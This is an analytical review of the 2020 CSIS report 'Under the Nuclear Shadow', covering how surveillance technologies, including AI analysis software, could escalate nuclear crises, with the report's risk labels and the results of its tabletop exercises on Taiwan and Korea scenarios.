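# "Under the Nuclear Shadow": the 2020 CSIS study of surveillance technology and nuclear crises

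## What the report asked and how it sorted the technologies

*Under the Nuclear Shadow* is a report on surveillance technology and nuclear crises by Rebecca Hersman, Reja Younis, Bryce Farabaugh, Bethany Goldblum and Andrew Reddie. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington, published it on 18 March 2020. It followed a two-year study by the CSIS Project on Nuclear Issues and the Nuclear Policy Working Group at the University of California, Berkeley. The Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the work. The team used only unclassified, public sources and warned that some surveillance equipment might be more advanced than those sources indicate.

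"Under the Nuclear Shadow" asks whether the way a state gathers information during a nuclear crisis can make the crisis worse. For most of the nuclear age, the usual answer was no. Hersman, Younis and colleagues write that strategists believed better information lowered the chance of a terrible mistake and that a state could collect it at little risk.

Two definitions explain why people believed this. Strategic situational awareness is the ability to characterise the operating environment (which forces the adversary has, and where), to detect attacks, and to tell real attacks from false alarms. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first for fear that the other is about to. The second definition comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked out much of the theory of deterrence. A government with poor situational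 awareness may mistake a false alarm for an attack, or may fire its missiles for fear of losing them. Good warning reduces both risks because it gives leaders more time and less to guess about.

### Three periods of warning

Hersman and colleagues divide the history into three periods. In the first, from about 1950 to 1990, warning equipment was passive, distant and largely separate from conventional war. Their example is the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of radars in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom that began operating around 1960. The radars stood far outside Soviet territory and could detect a missile only after launch, so they gave Washington some time to respond but did not help it strike first. *When Is More Actually Less?*, an earlier CSIS essay from the same project, makes the same point about the US Navy's microphones on the ocean floor, which could detect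 passing submarines but could not search for them.

The separation between nuclear and conventional systems mattered as much as distance. Destroying a nuclear warning radar would have done little to help an army fighting a conventional war, and the victim would probably have seen the attack as the start of a nuclear strike. Adversaries therefore had good reason to leave such systems alone. The separation was never complete, though. The timeline in CSIS's *A study on Situational Awareness and Strategic Stability*, the project's home page, includes the RC-135, an American reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1964. Two variants watched for ballistic missile launches, while the rest had only conventional missions.

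Between about 1990 and 2020, the systems used for nuclear and conventional missions increasingly overlapped. In the Gulf War of 1991, American commanders used strategic satellites to find ordinary battlefield targets, and the practice continued. The overlap extended to much of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. The United States gave up several communications links that served only nuclear forces. Its Milstar satellites, and the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites that followed them, carried both nuclear and non-nuclear traffic. By 2018, according to Hersman and colleagues, every NC3 asset mentioned in the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review was dual-use, meaning it served both conventional and nuclear missions, except the controls on the delivery systems themselves.

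"Under the Nuclear Shadow" argues that from 2020 onward the dependence also runs the other way, with nuclear warning relying on conventional systems. Hypersonic weapons and long-range cruise missiles can evade the old radars and satellites, so the United States may have to detect them with surveillance systems that it built for conventional war. Some of these systems are easy to see or have to work close to the target. If an adversary shoots one down, it may mean to attack only a battlefield sensor, while the United States may fear an attack on its nuclear warning.

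This mixing of nuclear and conventional systems is one of three reasons that Hersman and colleagues give for doubting the old assumption. Another is that wars between nuclear-armed states have become more likely. For thirty years the United States had information dominance, meaning that it knew far more about its adversaries, and sooner, than they knew about it. But those adversaries, such as Iraq and al-Qaeda, had no nuclear weapons to use in response to American drones, while Russia, China and North Korea do. The third reason is that there is much more information, it arrives faster, and an adversary can plant some of it, so leaders may be overwhelmed by it or believe the wrong part. "Under the Nuclear Shadow" then traces three routes to escalation: provocation, entanglement and information complexity.

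Hersman and colleagues ask whether the new tools amount to evolution or revolution, but leave the question open because only hindsight could settle it. They cite a forecast that computing, AI and robotics might change more between 2020 and 2040 than other military technologies, which would favour revolution. On the side of evolution, they note that chip designers were running into trouble at the seven-nanometre scale and that some experts feared an "AI winter", a long slowdown in the field, though none came. They make the more modest claim that, however one judges each device, the devices together provide so much more information that the environment works differently.

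### The sorting method

The team first grouped the capabilities by function so that it could compare ones as different as a submarine-hunting robot and a piece of malware. Platforms are the vehicles and structures that get close enough to a target to observe it, such as satellites, drones and underwater vehicles. Critical enablers are the sensors and software that collect or analyse the data. Countering tools protect a state's own picture of events or disrupt the adversary's, for instance by jamming a satellite. The final list of 28 capabilities has 13 platforms, 12 critical enablers and 3 countering tools.

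The boundaries between categories are a little loose. Quantum computing is listed as a platform, though it doesn't carry sensors. *Understanding Situational Awareness Technologies and the Emerging Situational Awareness Ecosystem*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, gives microchip-enabled proximity cards as an example of a platform, but the final list puts credit-card-sized proximity sensors among the critical enablers.

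Next the team asked what each capability adds, and settled on six beneficial attributes:

- Vantage and range: the position from which a sensor looks, and how far it can see from there.
- Speed: a shorter gap between an adversary's act, or decision to act, and the moment a decision-maker hears of it.
- Undetectability: how hard it is for the adversary to notice that someone is watching.
- Precision: more detail, or more confidence in what the data show.
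- Persistence: watching without gaps.
- Resilience and reliability: continuing to work under attack, as a swarm of drones can after losing a few members.

Precision is a dominant attribute of 16 of the 28 capabilities, and vantage is a dominant attribute of 14. Speed, which the authors call a hallmark of new technologies, is a dominant attribute of only 5.

The last step was to ask how each capability might endanger crisis stability. In *Risk Factors of Situational Awareness Technology and Strategic Stability*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues define eight risk factors and name the dominant ones for each capability, usually two but in a few cases three.

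| Risk factor | Meaning | Example | Capabilities with this as a dominant risk (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusive | Must enter the adversary's territory, airspace or networks | An underwater drone near a submarine base | 14 |
| Preemptive | Lets a state act against an adversary's move before it is complete | A sensor that spots mobile missiles before launch | 11 |
| Dual-use | Serves both conventional and nuclear missions | A satellite that supports both | 10 |
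| Clandestine | Depends on secrecy for its advantage and causes trouble if it comes to light | Modified plants that sense chemicals or radiation | 7 |
| Action-enabling | Opens new military options | A false signal that takes control of a satellite | 6 |
| Vulnerable | The adversary can deny its use | A drone within reach of air defences | 5 |
| Predictive | Lets a state anticipate moves instead of reacting to them | Software that finds anomalies in patterns of behaviour | 3 |
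| Destructive | Disables or degrades an adversary's system | A jammer that cuts a satellite's communications | 3 |

*Under the Nuclear Shadow* distinguishes between three overlapping terms: "predictive", "preemptive" and "action-enabling". Software that forecasts a missile deployment is predictive, but it is not preemptive if it offers no way to stop the deployment. A drone that detects the missiles leaving their garrison in time for someone to bomb the road ahead of them is preemptive. An action-enabling tool provides a military option that did not exist before. Most writing on technology uses "dual-use" for things with both civilian and military uses. CSIS's *Glossary* also includes a second sense, things with both conventional and nuclear uses, and the risk factor covers only that sense.

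The labels cluster by type of equipment. Every aircraft on the list, crewed or not, is labeled intrusive. Six of the sensors, including synthetic aperture radar (which makes detailed images through cloud), have the same two labels, dual-use and preemptive. So the report treats the vehicles as risky mostly because of where they go, and the sensors because of what they might reveal and what a state might then do about it.

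### Two entries, worked through

The report lists vantage and precision as the strengths of high-altitude long-endurance drones, and "intrusive" and "vulnerable" as their risks. One example, the American RQ-4 Global Hawk, can stay over an area for more than 34 hours. Hersman and colleagues imagine a crisis in which State A sends such a drone over State B. State B may see the flight as an act of war or as scouting for an imminent attack. If the drone survives, it may send back information so good that State A is tempted to strike while it can. If State B shoots it down, which modern air defences make fairly easy, State A must accept the loss or retaliate.

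That last step is why a drone's vulnerability is a danger to stability as well as to the drone. When a sensor is easy to shoot at, the adversary has an option short of war, and using it gives the sensor's owner a grievance. Without a crew aboard, the flight is easier to order, and the stakes are also lower for whoever decides to shoot.

The US Air Force has since retired much of its Global Hawk fleet, though the scenario does not depend on the model of aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Global Hawk* reports that the Air Force retired the most numerous version in 2022 and later converted it to a telemetry platform. Air Combat Command (2023) describes a later version, the Block 40, as the one in service.

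"Under the Nuclear Shadow" lists speed and precision as the strengths of AI analysis applications, and "predictive" and "vulnerable" as their risks. These programs sift video, imagery and intercepted signals and flag what a human analyst should look at. Its example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Such programs are useful because sensors collect far more than people can review.

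Predictive software can bring two states closer to fighting by working well, even if nobody makes an error. Suppose it finds a pattern that usually precedes a mobilisation, and analysts conclude that a snap invasion is coming. Their leaders then have a reason to act while they still can. The watched state also has a reason to use its missiles before it loses them if it suspects that its rival can see this far ahead.

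The "vulnerable" label concerns the risk of failure. *Artificial Intelligence Analysis Applications* (Frierson and Arias, 2019), a primer from the same project, describes an algorithm that grossly overestimated the number of air-defence and similar batteries in North Korea because burial sites there look much like batteries from above. That error was accidental, but an adversary could deliberately mislead such a system by feeding it false data or designing camouflage to fool the software, perhaps without deceiving a human observer. The two risks are worse together because a forecast encourages early action, which leaves less time to discover that the forecast was based on an error.

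Listing AI in a single row probably understates its role, because the drone swarms and autonomous vehicles on the list also rely on it, and analysis software can process data from nearly every sensor listed. "Predictive" is a dominant risk for only 3 of the 28 technologies, but a sensor without that label can still supply data to a program that has it.

### How much weight the labels can bear

The labels record the team's judgement, which changed during the project. *Smallsats* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2018) rated small satellites vulnerable, dual-use and predictive. The 2020 report, which Goldblum and Reddie co-wrote, listed the dominant risks of small satellites as preemptive and dual-use. Frierson and Arias had rated AI analysis vulnerable, clandestine and dual-use, but the report kept only "vulnerable" from that list. The ratings changed most for pseudo-satellites, solar-powered aircraft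 that can hover over one area for weeks. *High Altitude Pseudo-Satellites* (Vicente Valdez and Wheeler, 2019) rated them predictive, preemptive and dual-use, while the final report rated them intrusive and vulnerable.

Some of this comes from simplification, since CSIS's earlier essay gave cyber espionage seven of the eight risk factors and a list of dominant traits has to drop most of them. The problem with pseudo-satellites is more basic. No single label fits them because the risk depends on how a state uses them. Vicente Valdez and Wheeler point out that these aircraft can scan the horizon up to 400 kilometres away. A state that flies one outside a small country's borders isn't intruding, but flying one into the interior of a large country plainly is an intrusion.

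The list has a similar problem with sensors and the platforms that carry them. Hersman and colleagues say that a sensor is useful only when a platform carries it, yet they rate sensors and platforms in separate rows. Synthetic aperture radar is assigned the same two risks whether it is carried by a satellite, which may lawfully pass over any country, or by a drone inside hostile airspace. The list has no entry for either combination, though a leader in a crisis would be choosing between them.

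The method also does not give a probability of escalation. It has no scores or weights, and the tally of 14 intrusive capabilities and 3 predictive ones partly reflects how many drones the team chose to include, so it does not measure how dangerous each type is. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about any surveillance tool before using it: whether it has to cross a border, what happens if the adversary finds it, and whether the adversary could mistake its purpose. Players in the team's eight tabletop exercises had to decide which of the same 28 capabilities they would dare to use.

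## Three routes from surveillance to escalation

Leaders can learn from a label such as "intrusive" that a surveillance tool is dangerous, but not how its use could end in nuclear war. Younis and colleagues describe three chains of action and reaction that could lead there: provocation, entanglement and information complexity. They discuss the chains separately but expect that a real crisis could set off several at once.

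### Provocation

In the provocation route, surveillance leads to escalation because it looks offensive to the watched state or tempts the watching state to strike first. State A's drone over State B can do both. State A may mean the flight defensively, but State B can't see the drone's orders and may not know whether it is armed, because armed and unarmed drones look much alike. Younis and colleagues cite the political scientists Robert Jervis and Mira Rapp-Hooper, who warn that people tend to assume others will understand their actions as intended. If State B shoots, State A may well see this as an unprovoked attack.

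If the drone gets through and finds State B's missiles, State A may think that a quick conventional strike would end the crisis on good terms. State B can foresee this, so it may move the missiles to protect them. That could give State A a reason to strike quickly, either because it mistakes the move for preparation to launch or because it sees that it is about to lose its chance.

How dangerous surveillance is depends on the two states' arsenals. If both could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, knowing where some of the other's weapons are changes little, and openness may even ease tensions. North Korea has a much smaller force and moves its missiles around to protect them. Younis and colleagues argue that if it suspected the United States could track and destroy those missiles, it might assume that any American surveillance aircraft in its airspace was looking for them, whatever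 the aircraft's real mission. Its leaders would then feel pressure to use the missiles before losing them. Better tracking would also make a disarming strike look more feasible to Washington. Satellites add to the problem because they are harder to stop than drones, and improved data processing now lets satellite radar detect moving vehicles and determine their speed and direction.

Computer networks pose a similar problem because spies and saboteurs break in using much the same techniques, and an intruder who only reads messages can later add destructive software. Younis and colleagues imagine a case in which State A regards its intrusion as part of the constant, routine probing between states, but State B discovers it during a crisis, on a network that may also carry nuclear orders.

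Most of the drone scenario played out in June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which American officials denied. President Trump reportedly approved strikes on Iranian targets, then called them off. According to CSIS's essay from that summer, this was a fairly mild case because Iran had no nuclear weapons, the aircraft was a familiar type, and the US Navy had operated around the strait for decades.

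Trump later remarked, "We had nobody in the drone," and said that a crew would have made a big difference. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested that idea with 28 people who had military experience. Seven teams each planned the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a drone, and the other three had lost a crewed plane and the four people aboard. Members of the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, while an army colonel on one of the other teams said, "The gloves are off." All three crewed-plane teams recommended military strikes, and none of the drone teams did.

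Seven teams is a small sample, but if three of them had been going to strike regardless of what they had lost, the chance that those three would be exactly the ones that lost crewed aircraft is only 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 military officers and found the same pattern, even when the pilot survived.

This weakens one link in the provocation chain, since the owner of a lost drone seems fairly willing to accept the loss. But in a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be readier to shoot at drones, so there could be more incidents even if each is less serious. The aircraft in the main experiment was also flying over an American ally, and nobody played Katunia. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the more frightening possibility that the watched state fears for its nuclear weapons and acts first.

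The United States was the one being watched in early 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States. It passed over Montana, where the US Air Force keeps nuclear missiles in silos. China said it was a civilian weather craft that had blown off course, while Washington said it was there to spy. American forces waited until it was over the Atlantic and shot it down on 4 February. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, postponed a trip to Beijing, and China declined a call between the two countries' defence chiefs.

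The balloon crossed a border, had a disputed purpose and passed near nuclear weapons, yet the dispute stayed diplomatic. That is some evidence that intrusion alone needn't lead to fighting. But the two countries were not in a military crisis, and the balloon did little to endanger the silos because China already knew where they were. A country that hides a few mobile missiles and expects an attack that week might react very differently. The refused call is also a bad sign, because talking is the obvious way to clear up what a stray aircraft is doing.

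A state can interrupt the path to escalation earlier by watching from outside the border or by watching openly. Younis and colleagues accept that surveillance could calm a crisis if it confirmed that nobody was preparing to attack. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* gives the example of satellite images, which can help outsiders check the nuclear threats Russia has made since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

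### Entanglement

Entanglement is escalation because the parties cannot tell nuclear risks from conventional ones. Earlier research concentrated on weapons and the systems that command them. Younis and colleagues extend the idea to the gathering of information, and give four overlapping reasons why it could cause escalation:

- Warning and communications systems no longer have a clear boundary between nuclear and conventional use.
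- Conventional sensors are getting better at finding nuclear forces. A drone that tracks ordinary submarines may also find the ones that carry nuclear missiles.
- Hypersonic and cruise missiles give less warning, so states want to watch them before launch.
- An attack on a sensor that mainly serves conventional forces can still cause nuclear fears, especially if leaders depend on that sensor to make decisions.

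The clearest case is an attack on an early-warning satellite. Until the mid-1980s, the United States used its early-warning satellites only to detect nuclear missile launches. The newer Space-Based Infrared System also guides missile defences and gathers intelligence for conventional operations, which makes it a useful target in a conventional war. Some Chinese experts have argued that China should consider acting against such satellites in a war with the United States, so that its conventional missiles can get past missile defences to targets in the region.

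Losing these satellites in the middle of a war would look different to Washington, because they also warn it of nuclear missiles heading for American cities. The United States could safely wait if China only wanted to win the conventional battle, but waiting could be disastrous if China was blinding it before a nuclear attack. American leaders might raise the alert level of their nuclear forces as a precaution, and China would then have to decide what that meant. Jamming a satellite is less drastic than destroying it because the jammer can be switched off, but the victim doesn't know when that will happen.

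This chain of events can stop if the United States has other sensors that show no attack, or if it can be wrong for a while without losing its ability to retaliate. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) suggest that if the United States gave up its land-based missiles, which an enemy could destroy in their silos, it could wait for proof that nuclear weapons had landed before retaliating.

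Ukraine provided a partial test in May 2024, when its drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia. A few days later, they attacked another near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan. Ukraine reportedly believed that Russia was using the radars to track its weapons. The radars were also part of Russia's system for detecting a nuclear attack, and Russia's published nuclear policy allowed nuclear use if an enemy struck sites it needed for nuclear retaliation. American officials privately told Kyiv they were worried, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

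Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars show that a conventional attack on a nuclear-warning sensor doesn't automatically start a nuclear war. They are weaker evidence about the satellite scenario, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. To see the strikes as preparation for a nuclear attack, Moscow would have had to believe that the United States was behind them and about to launch. Russia also had other warning radars and satellites.

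The radar and balloon episodes are also too few to be very reassuring. If each had carried a 5 percent chance of nuclear escalation, which would be alarmingly high, there would still have been about a 90 percent chance that neither led to it. Two quiet outcomes show that escalation isn't nearly certain, but they aren't enough to distinguish a small risk from none.

### Information complexity

Escalation through information complexity happens when decision-makers cannot seek, manage or interpret information well. New sensors may send a government more reports than its staff can check, including some that are contradictory or false. Unlike the other two routes, this one can begin without anyone misreading an aircraft or a satellite attack.

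One possible result is decision paralysis, in which leaders can't decide in time because they have too much information or too little. Younis and colleagues cite an experiment by Marusich and colleagues that used simulated command-and-control tasks. Participants given more relevant information did not perform better, and they reported understanding the situation less well and trusting their team-mates less. In a crisis, failing to decide has its own consequences because the adversary keeps acting in the meantime.

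The other result is a biased decision. People under pressure tend to give too much weight to the first thing they hear, to whatever comes to mind easily, and to evidence for what they already believe. Younis and colleagues give an example from 1956, during the Suez Crisis and the Hungarian Revolution. A Soviet naval exercise, the crash of a British jet in Syria and mistaken radar reports of Soviet troop movements were unrelated, but together they gave the impression that the Soviet Union was about to intervene in Egypt. Software that combines many sources quickly could make such coincidences look more convincing.

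A sensible person in the right place can still break this chain. Trinkunas and Lin recount how a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base in Minnesota during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The alert spread to other bases, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, signalling the start of a war. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

AI makes it harder to know when to overrule the machine. Younis and colleagues divide decision-makers into two camps. One camp, the sceptics, discards AI outputs it can't explain. An AI system may be useful because it detects patterns that people miss, but a leader who doesn't recognise those patterns as warning signs may ignore them. Leaders also have a political reason for caution, because they have to defend their decisions in public and citing the software's output is a poor defence. Still, sceptics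 may hold AI to an unfair standard, because people overestimate how well humans can explain their own reasoning.

Believers, by contrast, associate advanced technology with success, especially when it is unfamiliar, and may accept an assessment that nobody can check independently. A crisis could get worse if sceptics miss a real warning or believers act on a false one.

Rejecting correct output from an automated system and relying on faulty output have both contributed to deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output and shot the plane down. In 2003, faulty identification by Patriot missile systems contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that the units'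 established practice was to default to the automated settings.

Horowitz and Kahn also tested who trusts AI too little and who trusts it too much. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an algorithm or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that the two camps may partly reflect how much people know about AI. If so, a short introductory briefing could lead a sceptic to trust AI too much, though the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone as they learned.

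Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets first identified a target, then received advice and could change their answer. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Military education may explain this, but the comparison isn't proof. A 12-minute survey is also very different from a nuclear crisis, in which cadets would not make the final decision.

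Better software won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-trusted an automated aid more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who use a system that rarely fails get little practice at catching its errors.

Training may help with some of this. Younis and colleagues cite experiments by Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in which people played computer games that gave them personal feedback, practice and ways to correct their mistakes. Six cognitive biases fell by over 30 percent immediately after play and were still over 20 percent lower than before up to three months later. Those are large effects for a single session, but the experiments dealt with general biases, such as favouring evidence for one's own view, and did not test trust in AI or decisions under threat of attack. A leader might also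 face a crisis years after the training.

Decision-makers have less and less time for second thoughts. Kahn and colleagues describe how, in the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, named after Project Maven, to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. Leaders might also get different advice depending on which language model their staff use, since *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of these models in simulated nuclear crises, reports systematic differences between them.

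### Technology or politics?

Some scholars think this account blames technology too much. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, examined three Cold War cases and found little sign that new technology was the main cause of escalation that leaders could otherwise have avoided. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* summarises her as arguing that technology may sometimes be necessary for escalation but is not an independent cause. A government that wants to escalate may need a certain weapon or sensor, but having it doesn't make the government want to escalate.

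Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, argues that politics matters more than technology. He notes that Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. He thinks the main danger is that new technology will help Russia or China attack a neighbour, and he expects the United States and its allies to use it mostly to protect the existing order. He also calls "use it or lose it" a false dilemma, because a state that fears for its missiles has many choices besides launching them or waiting to be disarmed.

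Kroenig is right about the choices, and this is probably the best reason to think the provocation chain would usually stop short of nuclear war. Some of the alternatives carry their own risks, though. A state that disperses its missiles avoids the dilemma, but its rival may think it is preparing to fire.

His point about American intentions is also weaker for small states. He finds it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using a new military advantage to attack Russia or China, but accepts that it might use force against North Korea or Iran, and it has since attacked Iran. North Korea's fear of American surveillance therefore has a political basis and doesn't depend on a misunderstanding of technology. Better sensors make that fear more urgent.

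The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kroenig's count of crises concerns who starts them, and ambition may explain why two countries are close to war. Younis and colleagues ask what happens once a crisis is under way, when a commander can't infer from a rival's ambitions why a satellite has gone silent.

Trinkunas and Lin report that the contributors to their roundtable are mostly pessimistic about the short and medium term. They also describe ways technology could help, such as false signals that might protect mobile missiles from an enemy's sensors and leave an attacker unsure that a first strike would work. They note that drones, cyber operations and satellite intelligence have not so far led to nuclear escalation in Ukraine, but think it too early to draw a firm lesson. These tools have been used heavily against a nuclear power in the war, but the United States and Russia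 have not fought each other directly, so neither has had to decide whether the other was using them to prepare a nuclear strike.

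## What the eight tabletop exercises found

There are few historical examples of leaders deciding, during a nuclear crisis, whether to send a drone swarm or break into a rival's network. To see how people might choose, the CSIS team ran tabletop exercises, in which players take official roles and talk through a fictional crisis. Nearly 150 people took part in eight sessions between February and October 2019, including senior policy experts with government experience and younger scholars, researchers and operators.

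### Two crises and two teams

Five sessions used a scenario called "Blind Spot", set in 2024. After a close encounter between Chinese and Taiwanese naval vessels in the Taiwan Strait, China demands that Taiwan withdraw its navy from the strait. It also brings forward a live-fire exercise and extends the zone where it expects aircraft to identify themselves. Twelve hours before play begins, American warships near Taiwan report errors in satellite navigation, and several US satellites stop sending images of the region. The president wants to protect American forces, limit China's influence and reassure allies, all without escalation.

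The other three sessions used a scenario called "Risky Business", in which fighting has already started. North Korea has attacked the South Korean island of Baengnyeong, taken 50 marines hostage and occupied a ridge 20 kilometres inside South Korea. The president wants to restore the previous situation while preventing nuclear use and avoiding a full-scale war on the peninsula.

Each session had two teams. The technology team played the people who run surveillance at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It drew up a collection plan, which listed surveillance options and their targets. The policy team played a committee of senior officials who advise the president. The two teams discussed each option, and the technologists could argue for their plan, but only the policy team voted. The policy team could also attach guardrails, which were conditions on a tool's use, such as staying out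 of an adversary's airspace.

### The votes

Younis and colleagues report how many times each kind of tool was approved, out of the times a technology team offered it. One plan could include the same kind of tool several times, for instance with different targets.

| Capability | China | North Korea | Example of a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 | Send a diplomatic message as well |
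| Drones | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 | Stay out of the adversary's airspace |
| Manned stealth aircraft | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 | Stay out of Chinese airspace |
| Underwater vehicles | 9 of 15 | 1 of 3 | Stay out of territorial waters |
| Unmanned surface vessels | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 | Use only in international or contested waters |
| Cyber exploits | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 | Collect information without damaging anything |
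| AI analysis | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 | Test the software before a crisis |
| Compact sensors placed on land | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 | Tell the ally first |

In total, the policy teams approved 45 of 76 proposals in the China scenario (59 percent) and 33 of 48 in the Korean one (69 percent). They expressed much of their caution through the conditions they attached to approvals. Every drone approval, for example, came with limits on where the drone could fly.

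AI analysis did best, with eight approvals in nine votes. This is a little surprising, because the policy teams generally expected unfamiliar technology to fail. AI analysis probably did well because it sifts existing data without crossing a border, so it can mislead its owner but is unlikely to provoke anyone.

The policy teams set conditions for using AI. Operators had to have high confidence in the software, and it had to have been tested before the crisis. Nobody can meet the second condition once a crisis has begun, so it rules out any software that hasn't already been tested. Another guardrail allowed the United States to share the software's results with allies, but not its methods. Allies would then have to take an AI warning on trust when they most wanted to check it.

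### Why the policy teams were cautious

The technologists kept underestimating how careful the policy teams would be, and thought some of the teams' decisions were irrational. They saw the tools as working well in conventional wars and able to fill obvious gaps. The policy teams wanted to know what a risky tool would reveal that a safer one would not, and the technologists often couldn't tell them in any detail.

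Borders mattered a great deal to the policy teams, who treated a flight into sovereign airspace as both a legal provocation and a military risk, even when North Korea had already invaded its neighbour. They worried less about flights into areas that an adversary only claimed, such as China's extended air zone. In those areas they preferred surveillance that the adversary could see, partly because it would show that the United States rejected the claim.

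The policy teams treated surveillance as a signal, while the technologists were largely indifferent to what it might communicate. This affected their views on manned aircraft. Technologists nearly always advised against using them because drones could collect almost everything with less risk. Some policy teams wanted a crew aboard because the risk to the crew would show resolve and might make the adversary think harder before shooting. One group that met after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone decided to send manned, non-stealthy planes into the contested area before any drones.

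Stealth did little to persuade the policy teams. They accepted that it might help an aircraft survive but doubted that it would keep the aircraft hidden. A secret flight that the adversary discovered could also look more threatening than an open one.

Younis and colleagues conclude that the policy teams considered aircraft riskier than vessels. Players reasoned that pictures of a shot-down drone could spread on social media and push the president into responding, while an underwater vehicle could disappear without the public noticing, and Washington could deny that it had been there. But the vote totals don't show this preference. In the China scenario, policy teams approved drones and underwater vehicles at the same rate, 60 percent.

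The totals combine types of underwater vehicle that policy teams approved at different rates. In the China scenario, teams approved stationary nets of these vehicles at choke points all four times, but the more intrusive autonomous vehicles only a third of the time. This suggests that players cared more about how close a tool came to its target than about whether it operated in the air or underwater.

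### When caution leaves leaders uninformed

Younis and colleagues had expected to learn about the dangers of surveillance, but they had not fully foreseen that fear of escalation might leave leaders without information they need and so make a crisis more dangerous.

This was clearest with command systems. Policy teams could not find a good way to separate an adversary's nuclear command networks from its conventional ones, so they tended to reject anything aimed at either, even if it would only listen. They did so even when the crisis was much harder to manage without knowing what the adversary's leaders were deciding.

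The guardrails on cyber operations had a similar effect. Some groups insisted that any operation to degrade the adversary's picture of events be overt and reversible, so that nobody could mistake its purpose. But the available tools relied on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Announcing such an operation would invite the adversary to find and fix the flaw.

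Players in the Korean scenario worried less and approved cyber espionage every time. One said it would be "deeply irresponsible" not to learn as much as possible about North Korea's nuclear forces, and some discussed putting malicious code into North Korean networks. Several reasoned that North Korea's leaders probably assumed the United States was already targeting their NC3. The players were least careful with the country that has the most reason to fear losing its missiles, though their decisions were contentious and far from unanimous.

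However, the exercises don't show that missing information causes escalation. Younis and colleagues describe debates and votes, but no later round in which a policy team faced the consequences of forgoing information. Their conclusion is a reasonable inference from the discussions, but it still needs to be tested.

### How far to trust the results

CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* says that the team designed the sessions to inform a discussion and help players and observers learn, not to produce replicable, quantifiable data. The percentages therefore deserve less weight than the reasons players gave.

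The exercises also provide less evidence than the vote counts suggest. The 25 votes on drones in the Korean scenario came from only three sessions, so one persuasive player could have swung several of them. The difference in approvals for cyber exploits, 4 out of 7 for China and 3 out of 3 for North Korea, could be due to chance. If three of those ten proposals were going to fail in any scenario, there was a 29 percent chance that all three would fall in the China sessions.

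Even a large difference between the scenarios would be hard to interpret. North Korea is much weaker than China, and the Korean crisis was much further along, so either could explain why players took more risks. The players also differed, since only the CSIS Nuclear Scholars programme and the Kings Bay naval base hosted both scenarios, and the session for senior experts used only the Korean one.

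The text and the table also differ in places. According to the text, policy teams in the Korean scenario never approved manned aircraft, but the table records one approval in three. In the text, they approved the underwater nets three times out of four, but the table lists only three underwater proposals of any kind, with one approval. These may be simple mistakes, but with so few votes they change the result.

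The most important limit is that the published design describes no adversary team. Players guessed how China or North Korea would react to a drone, so their votes are evidence of what cautious Americans would approve, but not of whether a tool would actually cause escalation.

A later CSIS project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests that an opposing team can reveal pressures that an American team voting on a collection plan would have no reason to discover. Cancian and Heginbotham's *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* describes a game they ran 15 times. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was strongest when the China team's invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten the Communist Party.

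### Would a lost drone force the president's hand?

Other researchers have used wargames as experiments, giving different groups the same crisis with one fact changed and comparing their decisions. *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2019) described the results of one such study in January 2019, before the CSIS sessions began.

In one experiment, teams recommended strikes after losing a manned plane but not after losing a drone. This result bears on the policy teams' fear that a public shoot-down would force the United States to escalate. The teams that lost drones worried about looking weak, but they found other ways to respond. One moved later flights further from the border. Another planned to add fighter escorts, threatened sanctions and warned that it would use force after another attack.

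So the CSIS players probably overestimated how much the loss of one drone would limit a president's options. Lin-Greenberg used military players, though, and notes that elected officials might give more weight to public opinion, as the CSIS players feared. His teams also had only 30 minutes and faced a single loss, and a series of shoot-downs could be harder to dismiss.

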